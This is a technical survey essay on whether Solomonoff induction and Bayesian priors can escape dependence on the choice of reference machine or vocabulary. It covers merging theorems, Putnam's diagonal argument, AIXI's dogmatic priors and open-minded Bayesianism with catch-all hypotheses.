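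Müller proved that the random walk among universal machines doesn't settle into a stable distribution. He constructs an endless chain of universal machines. At machine number i, the walk reads i random bits. If they are all zeros, it returns to an ordinary machine, and otherwise it continues to machine number i + 1. The probabilities of continuing are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. Their product is about 0.29, so a walk that reaches the first machine has at least about that chance of never coming back. The share of time the walk spends at any particular machine therefore falls to zero.

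A smaller set of machines could avoid this problem, and Müller gives an example that does have a stationary distribution. But we can always rename the outputs of every machine in the set by some reversible rule, such as flipping the digits after the tenth. The machines simulate each other exactly as before, so the new set is as good as the old one. Renaming also proves directly that the method fails for the set of all universal machines. The method would have to give every string the same probability as infinitely many other strings, and these probabilities can't add up to 1 or less unless each is zero.

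Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because people can always choose different codes for the same objects. For example, one physicist might describe a gas by listing the positions of its particles first, and another might start with their velocities. The argument is convincing for any method that looks only at how machines relate to each other, since U and V are symmetrical in that respect. Whether the argument applies to a method that also uses facts about the physical world is less clear.

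### Physical size and other measures

Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, proposes such a method, with the universe itself as the reference machine. The complexity of a message x is the volume of the smallest physical machine M that emits it:

C(x) = min { volume(M) : M emits x }

A machine's prior probability falls exponentially with its volume, as e^(−λ × volume). Özkural uses this to answer the philosopher Panu Raatikainen, who had built awkward reference machines by renumbering programs unnaturally. A physical machine with a scrambled numbering would need extra volume to store the scrambling. The flipping device in V would presumably add volume too.

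This breaks the symmetry, but the odds then depend on λ, which Özkural would set to 1 unless physical considerations favour a smaller value. If a difference in size gives odds of 64 to 1, halving λ reduces them to 8 to 1. Özkural also offers six other measures based on energy, or on energy multiplied by time, and these could rank the same two machines differently. Whoever receives the message must still decide which frequencies of light stand for which digits.

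No one can yet calculate these volumes either, because science has no complete description of computation at the lowest level. Özkural accepts that for most practical problems the agent would need a memory bank of prior information, which makes the results depend on the agent again. Solomonoff had reportedly found an objective device himself but dismissed it because it contained no prior information.

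Goertzel (2020) raises a more basic problem in *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity*. If physics determines what is simple, physicists can't appeal to simplicity when they choose a theory of physics. Choosing the simplest reference machine leads to the same regress, because we would first need a way to measure the simplicity of machines. Goertzel allows that people who already accept a physical theory can use it to define an objective measure of simplicity. This is a fair defence of Özkural's idea for most purposes outside fundamental physics.

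Goertzel himself gives up the search for one correct measure and describes what all reasonable measures have in common. The complexity σ of a thing should be the lowest total cost of making it from parts:

σ(x) = min [σ(y) + σ(z) + cost of combining y and z]

The minimum is taken over every way of combining some y and z to produce x. Program length and running time both meet this condition. An agent can use several measures and prefer hypotheses that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no rival does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one.

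Pareto optimality sensibly rejects a program that is both longer and slower than its rival. But program length on U and program length on V are both acceptable measures. "Always zeros" scores 8 on U and 14 on V, while "ten zeros, then ones" scores 14 on U and 8 on V, so both are Pareto optimal. Goertzel acknowledges that different agents may use different measures and rank hypotheses in ways that can't be compared.

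### Choosing the weakest hypothesis

In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett (2023) drops length as a criterion and argues that an agent should choose the weakest hypothesis that accounts for what it has seen, meaning the one compatible with the most outcomes.

The definition starts from a vocabulary, a finite set of basic facts that are each true or false in each state of the world. A statement is a set of these facts that can all be true together. A statement's weakness is the number of statements that contain it, including itself, and its length is the number of facts it lists.

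Suppose the vocabulary has four facts about a digit: "early" (it is one of the first ten), "late", "zero" and "one". An agent that has seen ten zeros knows the correct completion of "early" is "early, zero". Two hypotheses give exactly this answer.

| Hypothesis | Statements that contain it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Zero" | "Zero"; "early, zero"; "late, zero" | 3 |
| "Early, zero" | "Early, zero" | 1 |

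The weaker hypothesis also covers late digits, so an agent that adopts it expects another zero, whereas the stronger one gives no prediction for them.

Here the weakest hypothesis is also the shortest, but this isn't always so. Bennett constructs a language with eleven basic facts and six possible outcomes, and a task that either of two hypotheses can solve. The shorter hypothesis lists one fact and is compatible with two outcomes, while the longer, weaker one lists two facts and is compatible with four. In ordinary language, "All things are blue crabs" is similarly short but rules out almost everything.

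Bennett's theorem concerns an agent that has a hypothesis for a small task and hopes that it will also work for a larger task containing the small one. If all tasks are equally probable, choosing the weakest sufficient hypothesis is both necessary and sufficient for the best chance of success. The proof counts possibilities. If n statements lie outside the known task, there are 2ⁿ ways to extend the task to them. A hypothesis that allows k of these statements generalises to 2ᵏ of the extensions, so its probability of generalising is

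2ᵏ / 2ⁿ

Each extra statement that the hypothesis allows doubles this probability. In the example with four facts, n is 6. "Zero" allows two of the six statements, which gives 4/64, and "early, zero" allows none, which gives 1/64.

This result holds because a less specific hypothesis contradicts fewer possibilities. Van Fraassen similarly argued that a more informative theory can't be more likely to be true. With no observations, the best hypothesis is the empty one, which assumes nothing. The agent would always choose this hypothesis if its choice didn't have to account for the known task.

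The theorem assumes that all tasks are equally probable. Bennett concedes that another criterion may do better on selected tasks, but defends equal weights as impartial. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's reply to Wolpert applies here too, since equal weights need justifying as much as unequal ones do.

### The arithmetic experiment

Bennett also compared the two criteria on binary addition and multiplication. For each operation, a program generated all 16 correct strings, each with four bits of input followed by four bits of output, and then deleted the bit at one position from every string. The task was to restore the missing bit. In each trial, the learner saw between 4 and 14 of the complete strings and produced two hypotheses that fitted them, the weakest and the shortest. A hypothesis generalised if it reproduced all 16 strings exactly. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number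 of examples.

| Operation | Examples seen | Weakest hypothesis generalised | Shortest hypothesis generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The weakest hypothesis generalised 1.1 to 5 times as often as the shortest. Both extremes come from trials with six examples, where neither criterion did well. In those trials, the difference for addition is well within the margin of error, and the factor of five compares 5% with 1%. The trials with ten or fourteen examples are better evidence, and in them the weakest hypothesis generalised two to three times as often.

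The experiment measured length in only one language, propositional logic with "not", "and" and "or". The rule for addition is long in that language but would be very short in one with "plus" as a basic operation. The results therefore show that the shortest formula in this language was a poor guide to arithmetic, but not how well length would work as a criterion in a better language.

### Whether weakness depends on the vocabulary

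Weakness doesn't depend on how long a statement is, but the agent still counts statements in its own vocabulary. Suppose we replace "zero" and "one" in the example with "zerone" and "onero". The agent has now seen ten early zerones, and the weakest sufficient hypothesis is "zerone", which has a weakness of 3 and predicts ones from the eleventh digit onwards. If the vocabulary contains all six words, "zero" and "zerone" both have a weakness of 7, so the criterion doesn't favour either.

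Treating all tasks as equally probable doesn't help, because the vocabulary also determines which tasks there are. Two agents with different vocabularies spread their probability evenly over different lists of tasks, as in Bertrand's chord paradox.

Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, considers a vocabulary with no restrictions. Such a vocabulary has a word for every possible fact, including one for each hypothesis, however intricate. Every hypothesis takes just one word, so they are all equally simple. Bennett concludes that complexity is an artefact of the vocabulary.

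This change affects weakness less than it affects length. In the unrestricted vocabulary, the weakness of a one-word hypothesis depends only on how many states of the world it is true in, which is the same for every agent that distinguishes the same states, whatever words the agent uses. The example has four states, since a digit can be early or late and zero or one. "Zero" and "zerone" are each true in two of them, so they are equally weak, and weakness no longer gives a reason to expect another zero.

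Real agents have finite vocabularies, and Bennett uses this to explain why simple hypotheses so often work. If an agent's short expressions stand for weak constraints, its short hypotheses will tend to generalise well. Bennett argues that natural selection favours versatile organisms, and therefore favours vocabularies of this kind. This could explain why simplicity in our own language has been a useful guide, but it has the same limitation as Quine's account, because a vocabulary built around "grue" would have been just as useful before the date in Goodman's riddle.

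## Whether more evidence removes the differences between agents

Agents may not need to agree on a description language or a prior if enough shared evidence would lead them to the same predictions anyway. Subjective Bayesians have often answered the charge of arbitrariness this way. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2021) quotes a 1963 paper by Savage and two colleagues, who thought this merging of opinions was one reason people call empirical research "objective".

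After ten zeros, Agent 1 gives "always zeros" a probability of 89.2%, and Agent 2 gives it 9.9%. If the next digit is also a zero, it refutes "ten zeros, then ones" and brings their probabilities for "always zeros" close together, at 99.5% and 95.8%.

### The merging theorem

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind. Suppose that P and Q are two agents' priors over all infinite strings of digits. We can measure how far apart they are by the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event A:

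d(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|

The distance is 0 if the agents agree about everything and 1 if one agent is certain of something to which the other gives zero probability. The events include claims about the whole future, such as "all the digits are zeros".

P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if every event that has probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. If this condition holds and both agents see the same first n digits, Eₙ, then with P-probability 1,

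sup |P(A | Eₙ) − Q(A | Eₙ)| → 0 as n → ∞

If the condition holds in both directions, the agents agree on which events have probability zero, and each is certain that they will come to agree about everything else. Two agents meet this condition whenever they mix the same list of hypotheses and each gives every hypothesis some positive weight. The theorem therefore applies even when their weights are very different, but it does not cover every difference in which hypotheses they include.

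Neth explains how defenders of Solomonoff prediction can use this result. An interpreter of c bits lets machine U run all of machine V's programs, so for every string x,

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_V(x)

With a 6-bit interpreter, U gives each string at least 1/64 of the probability that V gives it. Any event with positive probability under V therefore has positive probability under U, and the same argument works in reverse.

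Some programs print a few digits and then run forever without printing another, so the probabilities of a string's two continuations can add up to less than the probability of the string. Neth assumes that the agent has normalised the prior, which means rescaling it so that the two probabilities add up to that of the string, and takes the argument to still hold. The conclusion does hold at least for digits from a computable source, because normalising never lowers the probability of a string. The predictions from either machine therefore still converge to the source's true probabilities, and hence to each other.

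### What "almost surely" leaves out

In the merging theorem, "almost surely" means with probability 1 under the agent's own prior. An event with probability zero can still happen. For example, an agent that is certain a source is a fair coin gives each infinite string probability zero, yet the source will produce one of them.

Nielsen and Stewart cite the philosopher Clark Glymour's complaint that a similar theorem, on convergence to the truth, shows only that Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth, not that they will. The merging theorem likewise shows only that agents are certain their opinions will merge. Sterkenburg notes that for any two Solomonoff predictors there are strings on which their predictions never converge.

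In *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) study which strings lead to reliable merging when the priors are computable, considering only predictions of the next digit. They link reliable merging to strings that are random by the standard of the agent's own prior, which means roughly that the strings pass every test an algorithm could apply for being a typical product of that prior. This is reassuring for an agent whose prior is about right, but it doesn't address the original worry about agents with inaccurate priors.

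### Any number of zeros may be too few

The theorem gives no bound on how much evidence agents need before their predictions converge. Suppose an agent is like Agent 2 but assigns its 9% to "a million zeros, then ones". After seeing a million zeros, it still gives another zero a probability of only about 10%.

Solomonoff priors allow this too. The machine that reversed the odds by flipping every digit after the tenth could instead start flipping after the millionth, or after any other digit, which would make a one the more probable next digit at that point.

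Enough evidence will almost surely bring any two Solomonoff agents together, but no finite amount is enough for every pair. This is a serious objection because all actual evidence is finite. Neth grants that long-run convergence may be a desirable kind of objectivity, but points out that it gives no reason to expect the next emerald to be green rather than grue.

A finite amount of shared evidence can even increase disagreement. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two people agree that a coin is fair, but one gives an unrelated claim a probability of 10% and the other gives it 90%. Both give a probability of 50% to the statement "either the claim is true and the coin lands heads, or the claim is false and the coin lands tails". If both learn that the coin landed heads, the statement is true exactly when the claim is, so their probabilities for the statement move to 10% and 90%.

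In this case the toss only extends an old disagreement to a new statement. Nielsen and Stewart also give cases in which the largest disagreement about any event grows even though neither person has made a mistake. An earlier theorem had suggested that shared evidence could not move Bayesians in opposite directions when the possibilities lie along a single scale. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) shows that when the possibilities differ in several respects, Bayesian agents can move apart in all of them at once.

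### Putnam's diagonal argument

No algorithm can compute a Solomonoff prior, because that would require knowing which programs ever print a given string, and no algorithm can determine this for every program. Putnam showed in 1963 that any other method able to detect every computable pattern is also uncomputable.

Laplace's rule of succession illustrates the argument. Under this rule, after n zeros in N digits, the probability that the next digit is 0 is (n + 1)/(N + 2). Suppose an opponent always chooses the digit with the lower probability under the rule, or 0 when the two are equally probable.

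| Digit | Zeros so far | Laplace's probability of a zero | Digit chosen | Probability the rule gave that digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2nd | 1 of 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3rd | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4th | 2 of 3 | 3/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 5th | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 6th | 3 of 5 | 4/7 | 1 | 3/7 |

The result is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. The pattern is easy to spot, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct digit a probability above one half. It gives the first ten digits a probability of 1 in 2,772, lower than the 1 in 1,024 they would have under a fair coin. The rule counts the zeros but ignores their order, so its predictions can't reflect the alternation.

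An agent could repair the rule by adding "the digits alternate" to its hypothesis set, but the opponent can then apply the same procedure to the repaired rule and produce a different string. The procedure works against any predictor p that an algorithm can compute. The opponent's program runs p on the digits so far and prints a digit to which p gives a probability of at most 1/2. Since p is computable, so is the opponent's string. The probability that p gives to the first n digits is at most 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Every computable predictor therefore gives probability zero to some infinite computable string and never does better than chance on it.

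Putnam aimed the argument at Carnap's inductive logic, and Sterkenburg (2018) describes their exchange in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. Putnam wanted a method of induction to detect any computable pattern eventually, even one that depended on which positions in the string were prime. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and that he would consider only laws in which each digit depends on a fixed number of digits just before it. The restriction is reasonable, but "the digits alternate" satisfies it, so Laplace's rule fails by Carnap's standard too.

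Putnam thought that scientists avoid the problem because they keep proposing theories. They can accept the first proposed theory that fits all the data, and they will eventually settle on the true one if somebody proposes it. Sterkenburg replies that this comparison is unfair to Bayesians. If an algorithm supplies the proposals, the opponent can defeat the scientists' method too, and if the proposals come from outside, a Bayesian could also use them.

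### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff prediction usually answer the problem of computation by saying that agents can approximate the ideal. For example, an agent can run each program for a limited time and count only those that print the string in that time. As the limit rises, the string's estimated prior rises towards its true value.

Predictions are harder to approximate than priors because the probability of the next digit is a ratio of two priors. As the estimates of both priors rise, the estimate of their ratio can move up or down. Sterkenburg points out that the agent can't be sure that more computing will bring a prediction closer to its final value.

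Neth argues that the appeal to approximation also undermines the appeal to convergence. Any approximation that an agent can use is a computable predictor, so it gives probability zero to its own diagonal string, the one that Putnam's opponent would produce. If another approximation gives that string a positive probability, the two disagree about which events have probability zero, so the merging theorem no longer guarantees that they will agree. This can happen whether they approximate the priors of two different machines or the same prior in two different ways.

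The ideal priors converge, but nobody can compute them, and their computable approximations need not converge. Without a guarantee of convergence, we lose the main reason for thinking that the choice of machine doesn't matter. The argument doesn't show that any two approximations someone might build would disagree forever.

### Agreement or polarisation

Nielsen and Stewart prove what happens when the condition in the merging theorem fails. They split one agent's prior P into two parts:

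P = δPᵃ + (1 − δ)Pˢ

Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to the other agent's prior Q, and Pˢ gives probability 1 to an event that Q gives probability 0. If Q can be updated on any finite evidence that P can, then P gives probability δ to the two agents merging and 1 − δ to their polarising, meaning that the distance between them approaches its maximum of 1. P gives probability 0 to any outcome in between, such as the distance settling at 0.6.

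We can apply this to Agent 1 and an agent that is certain the source is a fair coin. Agent 1 gave 90% to the coin and 10% to the two hypotheses without chance, so δ is 0.9 and Agent 1 thinks there is a 10% chance that the two agents will polarise. If the source prints only zeros, Agent 1 becomes almost certain that all the digits will be zeros, while the other agent always gives this probability zero. Yet the other agent is certain that they will merge, because it is certain that the digits are random and will soon rule out Agent 1's other hypotheses.

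Agents that are polarised in this sense can still agree about the next digit. Suppose that Agent 1 and a follower of Laplace's rule have both seen a thousand zeros. Both are almost certain that the next digit is a zero, but they disagree about whether the next thousand will all be zeros, which Laplace's rule makes only about 50% probable. They will always disagree about whether the zeros go on forever. Agreement about the next digit alone is weak merging, the kind that Huttegger and colleagues study. But if the digits alternate, a follower of Laplace's rule will keep giving the next digit a probability near 50%, while an agent that has allowed for the pattern will be almost certain of it.

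Nielsen and Stewart's theorem implies that absolute continuity is necessary, as well as sufficient, for an agent to be certain of merging. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) also proves a version of this. Someone who expects evidence to settle every disagreement must therefore assume that the agents agreed about a good deal to begin with.

### Requiring approximations to agree

A defender of the Solomonoff prior could accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero, and the merging theorem would then apply to them. Neth replies that these approximations would all give probability zero to the same diagonal strings. They would all rule out some computable patterns in advance, whereas the Solomonoff prior was supposed to be able to detect any computable pattern.

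How much this matters depends on which patterns the predictor misses. If it gives positive probability to every string that a program can print within a certain time limit, its diagonal string must take longer than that to print. An agent might be willing to ignore such patterns, but it would then be assuming something about the world that the theory doesn't support, and other agents might choose a different limit.

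Nielsen and Stewart doubt that rationality could require absolute continuity in general, because it isn't clear whose prior everyone should match. The condition is also a strange measure of how much people have in common. Two agents who give an event probabilities of 99% and 1% can satisfy it, but not if one gives it zero and the other one in a million. John Earman suggested that agreement about what has probability zero may be part of what makes a group a scientific community. If so, the theorem explains agreement only within a community.

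Another reply to Neth is that the agent's real probabilities are those of the uncomputable prior, and the approximation is only a tool for reporting them. Neth answers that a physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior, so it is unclear what would make the uncomputable prior the agent's own.

In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg calls the advice to aim for the Solomonoff prior as a standard "exceedingly weak". It rules out almost nothing, because for any computable method, someone could choose a universal machine and a time limit that make the method count as an approximation. It also doesn't tell an agent which of the infinitely many Solomonoff priors to approximate, or which approximations will predict well soon. In his view, the advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, which is sensible but doesn't require the theory of universal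 machines.

### Agents that choose what to observe

An agent that only predicts digits sees the same digits whatever it predicts. If an agent acts, its choices help determine what evidence it gets, so a bad prior can also persist because those choices keep the agent from seeing the evidence that would correct it.

The standard model is AIXI (Hutter, 2000), which has a Solomonoff-style prior over all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic prior" that can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy.

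Suppose an agent can press a left or a right button. On a scale from 0 to 1, pressing left from now on is worth 0.3 and pressing right from now on is worth 1. The agent's prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent presses left, but gives no reward ever again once it presses right. The rest goes to an ordinary universal prior. With one choice of weights from Leike and Hutter's proof, the shares are 90.9% and 9.1%.

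The agent expects 0.3 from pressing left and at most 0.091 (9.1% of the best possible future) from pressing right, so it presses left. The two parts of its prior predict the same results for pressing left, so those results never change the probability it gives each part. The agent therefore keeps pressing left forever, even though its prior gives the true environment a positive probability.

This doesn't contradict the merging theorem, because AIXI learns to predict the results of what it does but may never learn about the actions it avoids. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's performance depends on the choice of universal machine and that no invariance theorem can hold for it. Even in a task that rewards each correct prediction, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only a third of the digits right, which is worse than guessing. The result depends on the agent valuing rewards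 beyond the next one, since otherwise the threat of later punishment couldn't deter it.

The machine behind such a prior may not look especially contrived, since in this example it can imitate an ordinary machine with only four extra bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction to sets of environments that don't include the agent's own mixture.

The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if that environment were real. An agent with the dogmatic prior would then sometimes press the right button.

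Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove a stronger result for an agent that learns to predict its own future rewards directly and occasionally acts at random. With suitable settings, its expected future reward eventually stays as close as one likes to the best available. They cite an earlier proof that AIXI and other agents that never act at random can't achieve this across all computable environments. But Kim and Lee's own proof assumes that the agent's hypothesis set contains the true predictor of its rewards, so the result still depends on which hypotheses the agent can consider.

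Exploration can also be dangerous. If the right button ends all reward, an agent that presses it once loses all future reward, and it can't find out whether the threat is real without pressing it. Leike and Hutter note that one exploring agent has to take actions that it knows are very likely to lose it a great deal of reward. The definition of success leaves out some of this loss because it compares the agent with the best it could do from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a trap where no action earns any reward counts as performing perfectly from then on.

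## How an agent can allow for explanations it has not thought of

The convergence theorems assume that the agent's hypothesis set includes the truth from the start. Real agents begin with a few hypotheses and add others when someone thinks of them. Philosophers call this awareness growth, and standard Bayesian updating has no step for it.

### Why a new hypothesis starts at zero

A Bayesian agent's probabilities for its hypotheses add up to 1, so the agent is certain that one of them is true and gives every other explanation a probability of zero. Bayes' theorem multiplies priors by likelihoods, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

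*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) illustrates the problem with a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion if the kitchen is careful and 1 in 3,125 if it is careless. If the inspector first thought the two equally probable, she is now 99.99997% sure that the kitchen is careless.

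Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated. Every test would then be positive, so this hypothesis has a likelihood of 1. If she had started with all three hypotheses and thought them equally probable, the probability of a careless kitchen would now be about 0.03%. Her arithmetic was correct both times, but she had been nearly certain because she had considered only two hypotheses.

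The British statistician George Barnard told Leonard Savage that probabilities add up to 1 only if they cover every possibility, and that nobody can ever list every hypothesis that might explain the data. Their discussion was published in 1962, and a blog reprinted it as Barnard's *The “catch-all” factor* (2015).

### Shimony's catch-all

In 1970 the American philosopher Abner Shimony suggested adding one more entry to the list, the catch-all, which is true if all the named hypotheses are false. Suppose that the named hypotheses are A and B. If the catch-all has a prior of τ and gives the evidence a probability of x, then

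P(A | E) = P(E | A) P(A) / [P(E | A) P(A) + P(E | B) P(B) + τx]

The agent is no longer certain that A or B is true, but it now needs a value for x. The catch-all makes no predictions of its own. It covers some theories that guarantee the evidence and others that rule it out, and x is an average over all of them, with weights that nobody knows how to choose.

Suppose the agent assigns a prior of 0.5 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.2 to the catch-all. It then makes an observation that has a probability of 0.2 under A and 0.1 under B.

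| Probability of the evidence under the catch-all (x) | A afterwards | B afterwards | Catch-all afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.9% | 23.1% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 66.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| 0.5 | 43.5% | 13.0% | 43.5% |
| 1 | 30.3% | 9.1% | 60.6% |

The same observation can leave A's probability well above or well below one half. The prior of 0.2 is just as hard to defend as any value of x, and Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a number. Without that number, A's probability could be anything up to 76.9%. But A is 10/3 times as probable as B in every row, because the unknown term appears in both calculations and cancels.

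### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn build their "open-minded Bayesianism" on these ratios. In the "silent" version, the agent states every probability as conditional on one of the named hypotheses being true, and doesn't mention the catch-all. In the "vocal" version, the agent includes the catch-all's prior and likelihood in its calculations as symbols without values. They recommend a hybrid, in which the agent uses the silent version until someone proposes a new theory, and the vocal version while adding that theory to its hypotheses.

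When the agent learns of a new theory, it takes the theory's prior from the catch-all, a step the philosopher John Earman called "shaving off". It then works out how probable the new theory makes the evidence already collected, and updates as if the theory had been on the list from the start.

Suppose somebody now proposes a theory C, and the agent moves 0.15 from the catch-all to C, so the catch-all keeps 0.05. (Wenmackers and Romeijn would leave the catch-all's prior as a symbol, but numbers make the steps easier to follow.) A and B keep their priors of 0.5 and 0.3, so the ratio between them is still 5 to 3. If we assume that one of the named theories is true, A's prior falls from 62.5% to 52.6% and B's from 37.5% to 31.6%, while C enters at 15.8%.

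The agent can then bring in the observation it has already made. Suppose that C gives it a probability of 0.8.

| Hypothesis | Prior before C | Prior after C | Likelihood of the old evidence | Share among named theories before C | Share among named theories after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 76.9% | 40% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 23.1% | 12% |
| C | none | 0.15 | 0.8 | none | 48% |
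| Catch-all | 0.20 | 0.05 | unknown | left out | left out |

The last two columns take the evidence into account. A is still 10/3 times as probable as B, but C has overtaken both.

The hybrid version also answers a puzzle that Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Scientists often count facts they already knew in favour of a new theory, yet an agent that has already updated on a fact can't update on it again. In the hybrid version, the agent goes back and gives the new theory a prior from before the fact was known, so the fact can count as evidence. The inspector can treat her five positive tests as strong evidence that the strips were contaminated, even though she did the tests before she thought of that explanation.

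Earman worried that shaving off probability from the catch-all would leave later theories with priors too small to compete. In the example, only 0.05 remains for them. Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that this happens only if the catch-all's prior has a definite value. If it has none, the agent can think of it as extremely close to 1 and can always take more probability from it for new theories.

A drawback of this reply, which Wenmackers and Romeijn openly accept, is that the agent never learns how probable any theory is. Their agent can say which available theory the evidence supports best, and by how much, but not whether that theory is more likely to be true than false. They therefore concede the part of the bad lot objection that van Fraassen cared about most.

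### A stream of theories made to fit

An agent that can add hypotheses should at least be able to learn the truth once somebody has proposed it. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's agents may fail to do so if new hypotheses keep arriving, because false ones can mislead them forever. Once new hypotheses stop arriving, the agent becomes an ordinary Bayesian with a fixed list, and has the usual guarantee of learning the truth if it is on the list.

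The silent version fails most easily, since it puts no limit on how much probability the agent can give each new explanation. The hybrid version seems safer, at least if the catch-all's prior has a definite value, because the new explanations can't receive more than that in total, but even this limit is not enough.

Suppose the source is a fair coin, and the agent has given this hypothesis a prior of 50% from the start. After twenty digits, somebody proposes that the source was bound to print exactly those twenty and has a 90% chance of printing a one next. The agent is suspicious and gives this proposal a prior of only 0.1%. But the twenty digits had a probability of about one in a million under the coin hypothesis and 1 under the proposal, so the proposal becomes about 2,100 times as probable as the coin. Unless some other hypothesis also fits very well, the agent now expects a one with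 nearly 90% confidence.

This can happen repeatedly. Each new proposal can take half as much probability from the catch-all as the one before, so the catch-all never runs out. Every further digit lowers the likelihood of the coin hypothesis and of the earlier proposals. After a long enough wait, a new hypothesis that fits all the digits so far will dominate, however small its prior is. The agent therefore makes bad predictions infinitely often, even though the truth is on its list. Sterkenburg and de Heide point out that this is the reverse of Earman's worry, because here new theories gain too much probability instead of too little.

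The truth's large prior doesn't protect the agent here, although it does in the ordinary theorem. There, every hypothesis with a positive prior contributes to the agent's predictions from the first digit onwards, so a hypothesis that fits the data perfectly has also helped the agent predict them. A hypothesis proposed late gets the same credit for earlier digits, even though it never helped anyone predict them.

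### The forward-looking repair

Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy is to withhold that credit. Their "forward-looking" agent follows the hybrid version with two requirements:

- The priors of all new hypotheses come from a reservoir of fixed size.
- When a hypothesis arrives, the agent sets its likelihood on the past data equal to the probability that the agent's own successive predictions gave those data.

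The agent treats a new explanation as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent itself did, so the old evidence neither helps nor hurts it. In the example with three theories, C would enter with a share of 15.8% instead of 48%, while A would have 64.8% and B 19.4%. The proposal about the twenty digits would start with a share close to its small prior and would gain more only by predicting later digits well.

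With these requirements, once somebody proposes the true hypothesis, the agent's probabilities for the next digit converge to the true ones with probability 1. This holds for any rule that uses the data to determine which hypotheses are added and with what probabilities. Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture but do not prove that the agent's opinions about the whole future converge too. They also leave open when an agent should look for new hypotheses.

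The first requirement brings back a definite limit, which Shimony wanted to avoid, as did Wenmackers and Romeijn. An agent can treat the limit as a working rule rather than an opinion about how likely the unknown theories are, but then the limit doesn't affect how confident the agent should be in any theory now.

The second requirement means that old evidence never supports a new theory. Sterkenburg and de Heide defend this as a neutral way to treat the new theory, which the agent then judges only by how well it predicts later data. They also mention that others could object to using the old evidence because it would count twice if people had already used it to devise the theory and judge its plausibility. This objection is a good reason to distrust the proposal about the twenty digits, but it is less convincing for the food inspector. If she gives contaminated strips an equal prior of one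 third, their probability is still one third after the five positive tests, and a careless kitchen gets nearly all of the rest. Two more positive tests would raise the odds to 12.5 to 1 in favour of contamination. But the idea that strips can be contaminated didn't depend on her results, and she could have thought of it before she ordered, so it seems wrong that the first five tests don't support it. A better rule would distinguish hypotheses that somebody built from the data from those that merely came to mind late, but the agent would need a way to tell them apart.

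### Whether the old ratios should survive

All of these schemes preserve the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities when a new hypothesis is added. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed this as a rule in 2013 and called it reverse Bayesianism. Ordinary updating also preserves the ratios among the remaining possibilities when others are removed.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep the relative probabilities of its existing explanations when it becomes aware of a new one. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and aren't just warm friends. Somebody then suggests something you hadn't thought of, that they might be planning a surprise party for your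 birthday. This makes an affair less probable relative to friendship.

Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving, but they had never considered special relativity. When Einstein proposed the theory, physicists changed their relative confidence in the two answers.

Steele and Stefánsson call these cases expansion, because the agent discovers a possibility beyond those it had listed. In refinement, the agent divides a possibility it had already listed. For example, suppose you know a cinema is showing either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. You then realise that the language may be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner prefers simple films, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more probable relative to a comedy.

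A defender of the rule could split each case into two steps. First you become aware of the new possibility and keep the old ratios, and then you learn something from it in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing in the second step could count as learning, so the only reason to suppose that the step exists is to save the rule.

The counterexamples are persuasive, but they count less against Wenmackers and Romeijn than against the general rule. The hypothesis "They are just friends" doesn't fix the probability of a secret visit, which depends on which reasons for a visit you can think of, and the party is a new one. The inspector's hypotheses each give an exact probability to every set of test results, and contaminated strips are a separate alternative to both. Thinking of the strips changes neither of the old likelihoods, so there is no obvious reason to change the ratio.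 Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may be defensible in restricted settings like this one, and they suggest keeping the ratio between two hypotheses the same when the new possibility is irrelevant to the choice between them.

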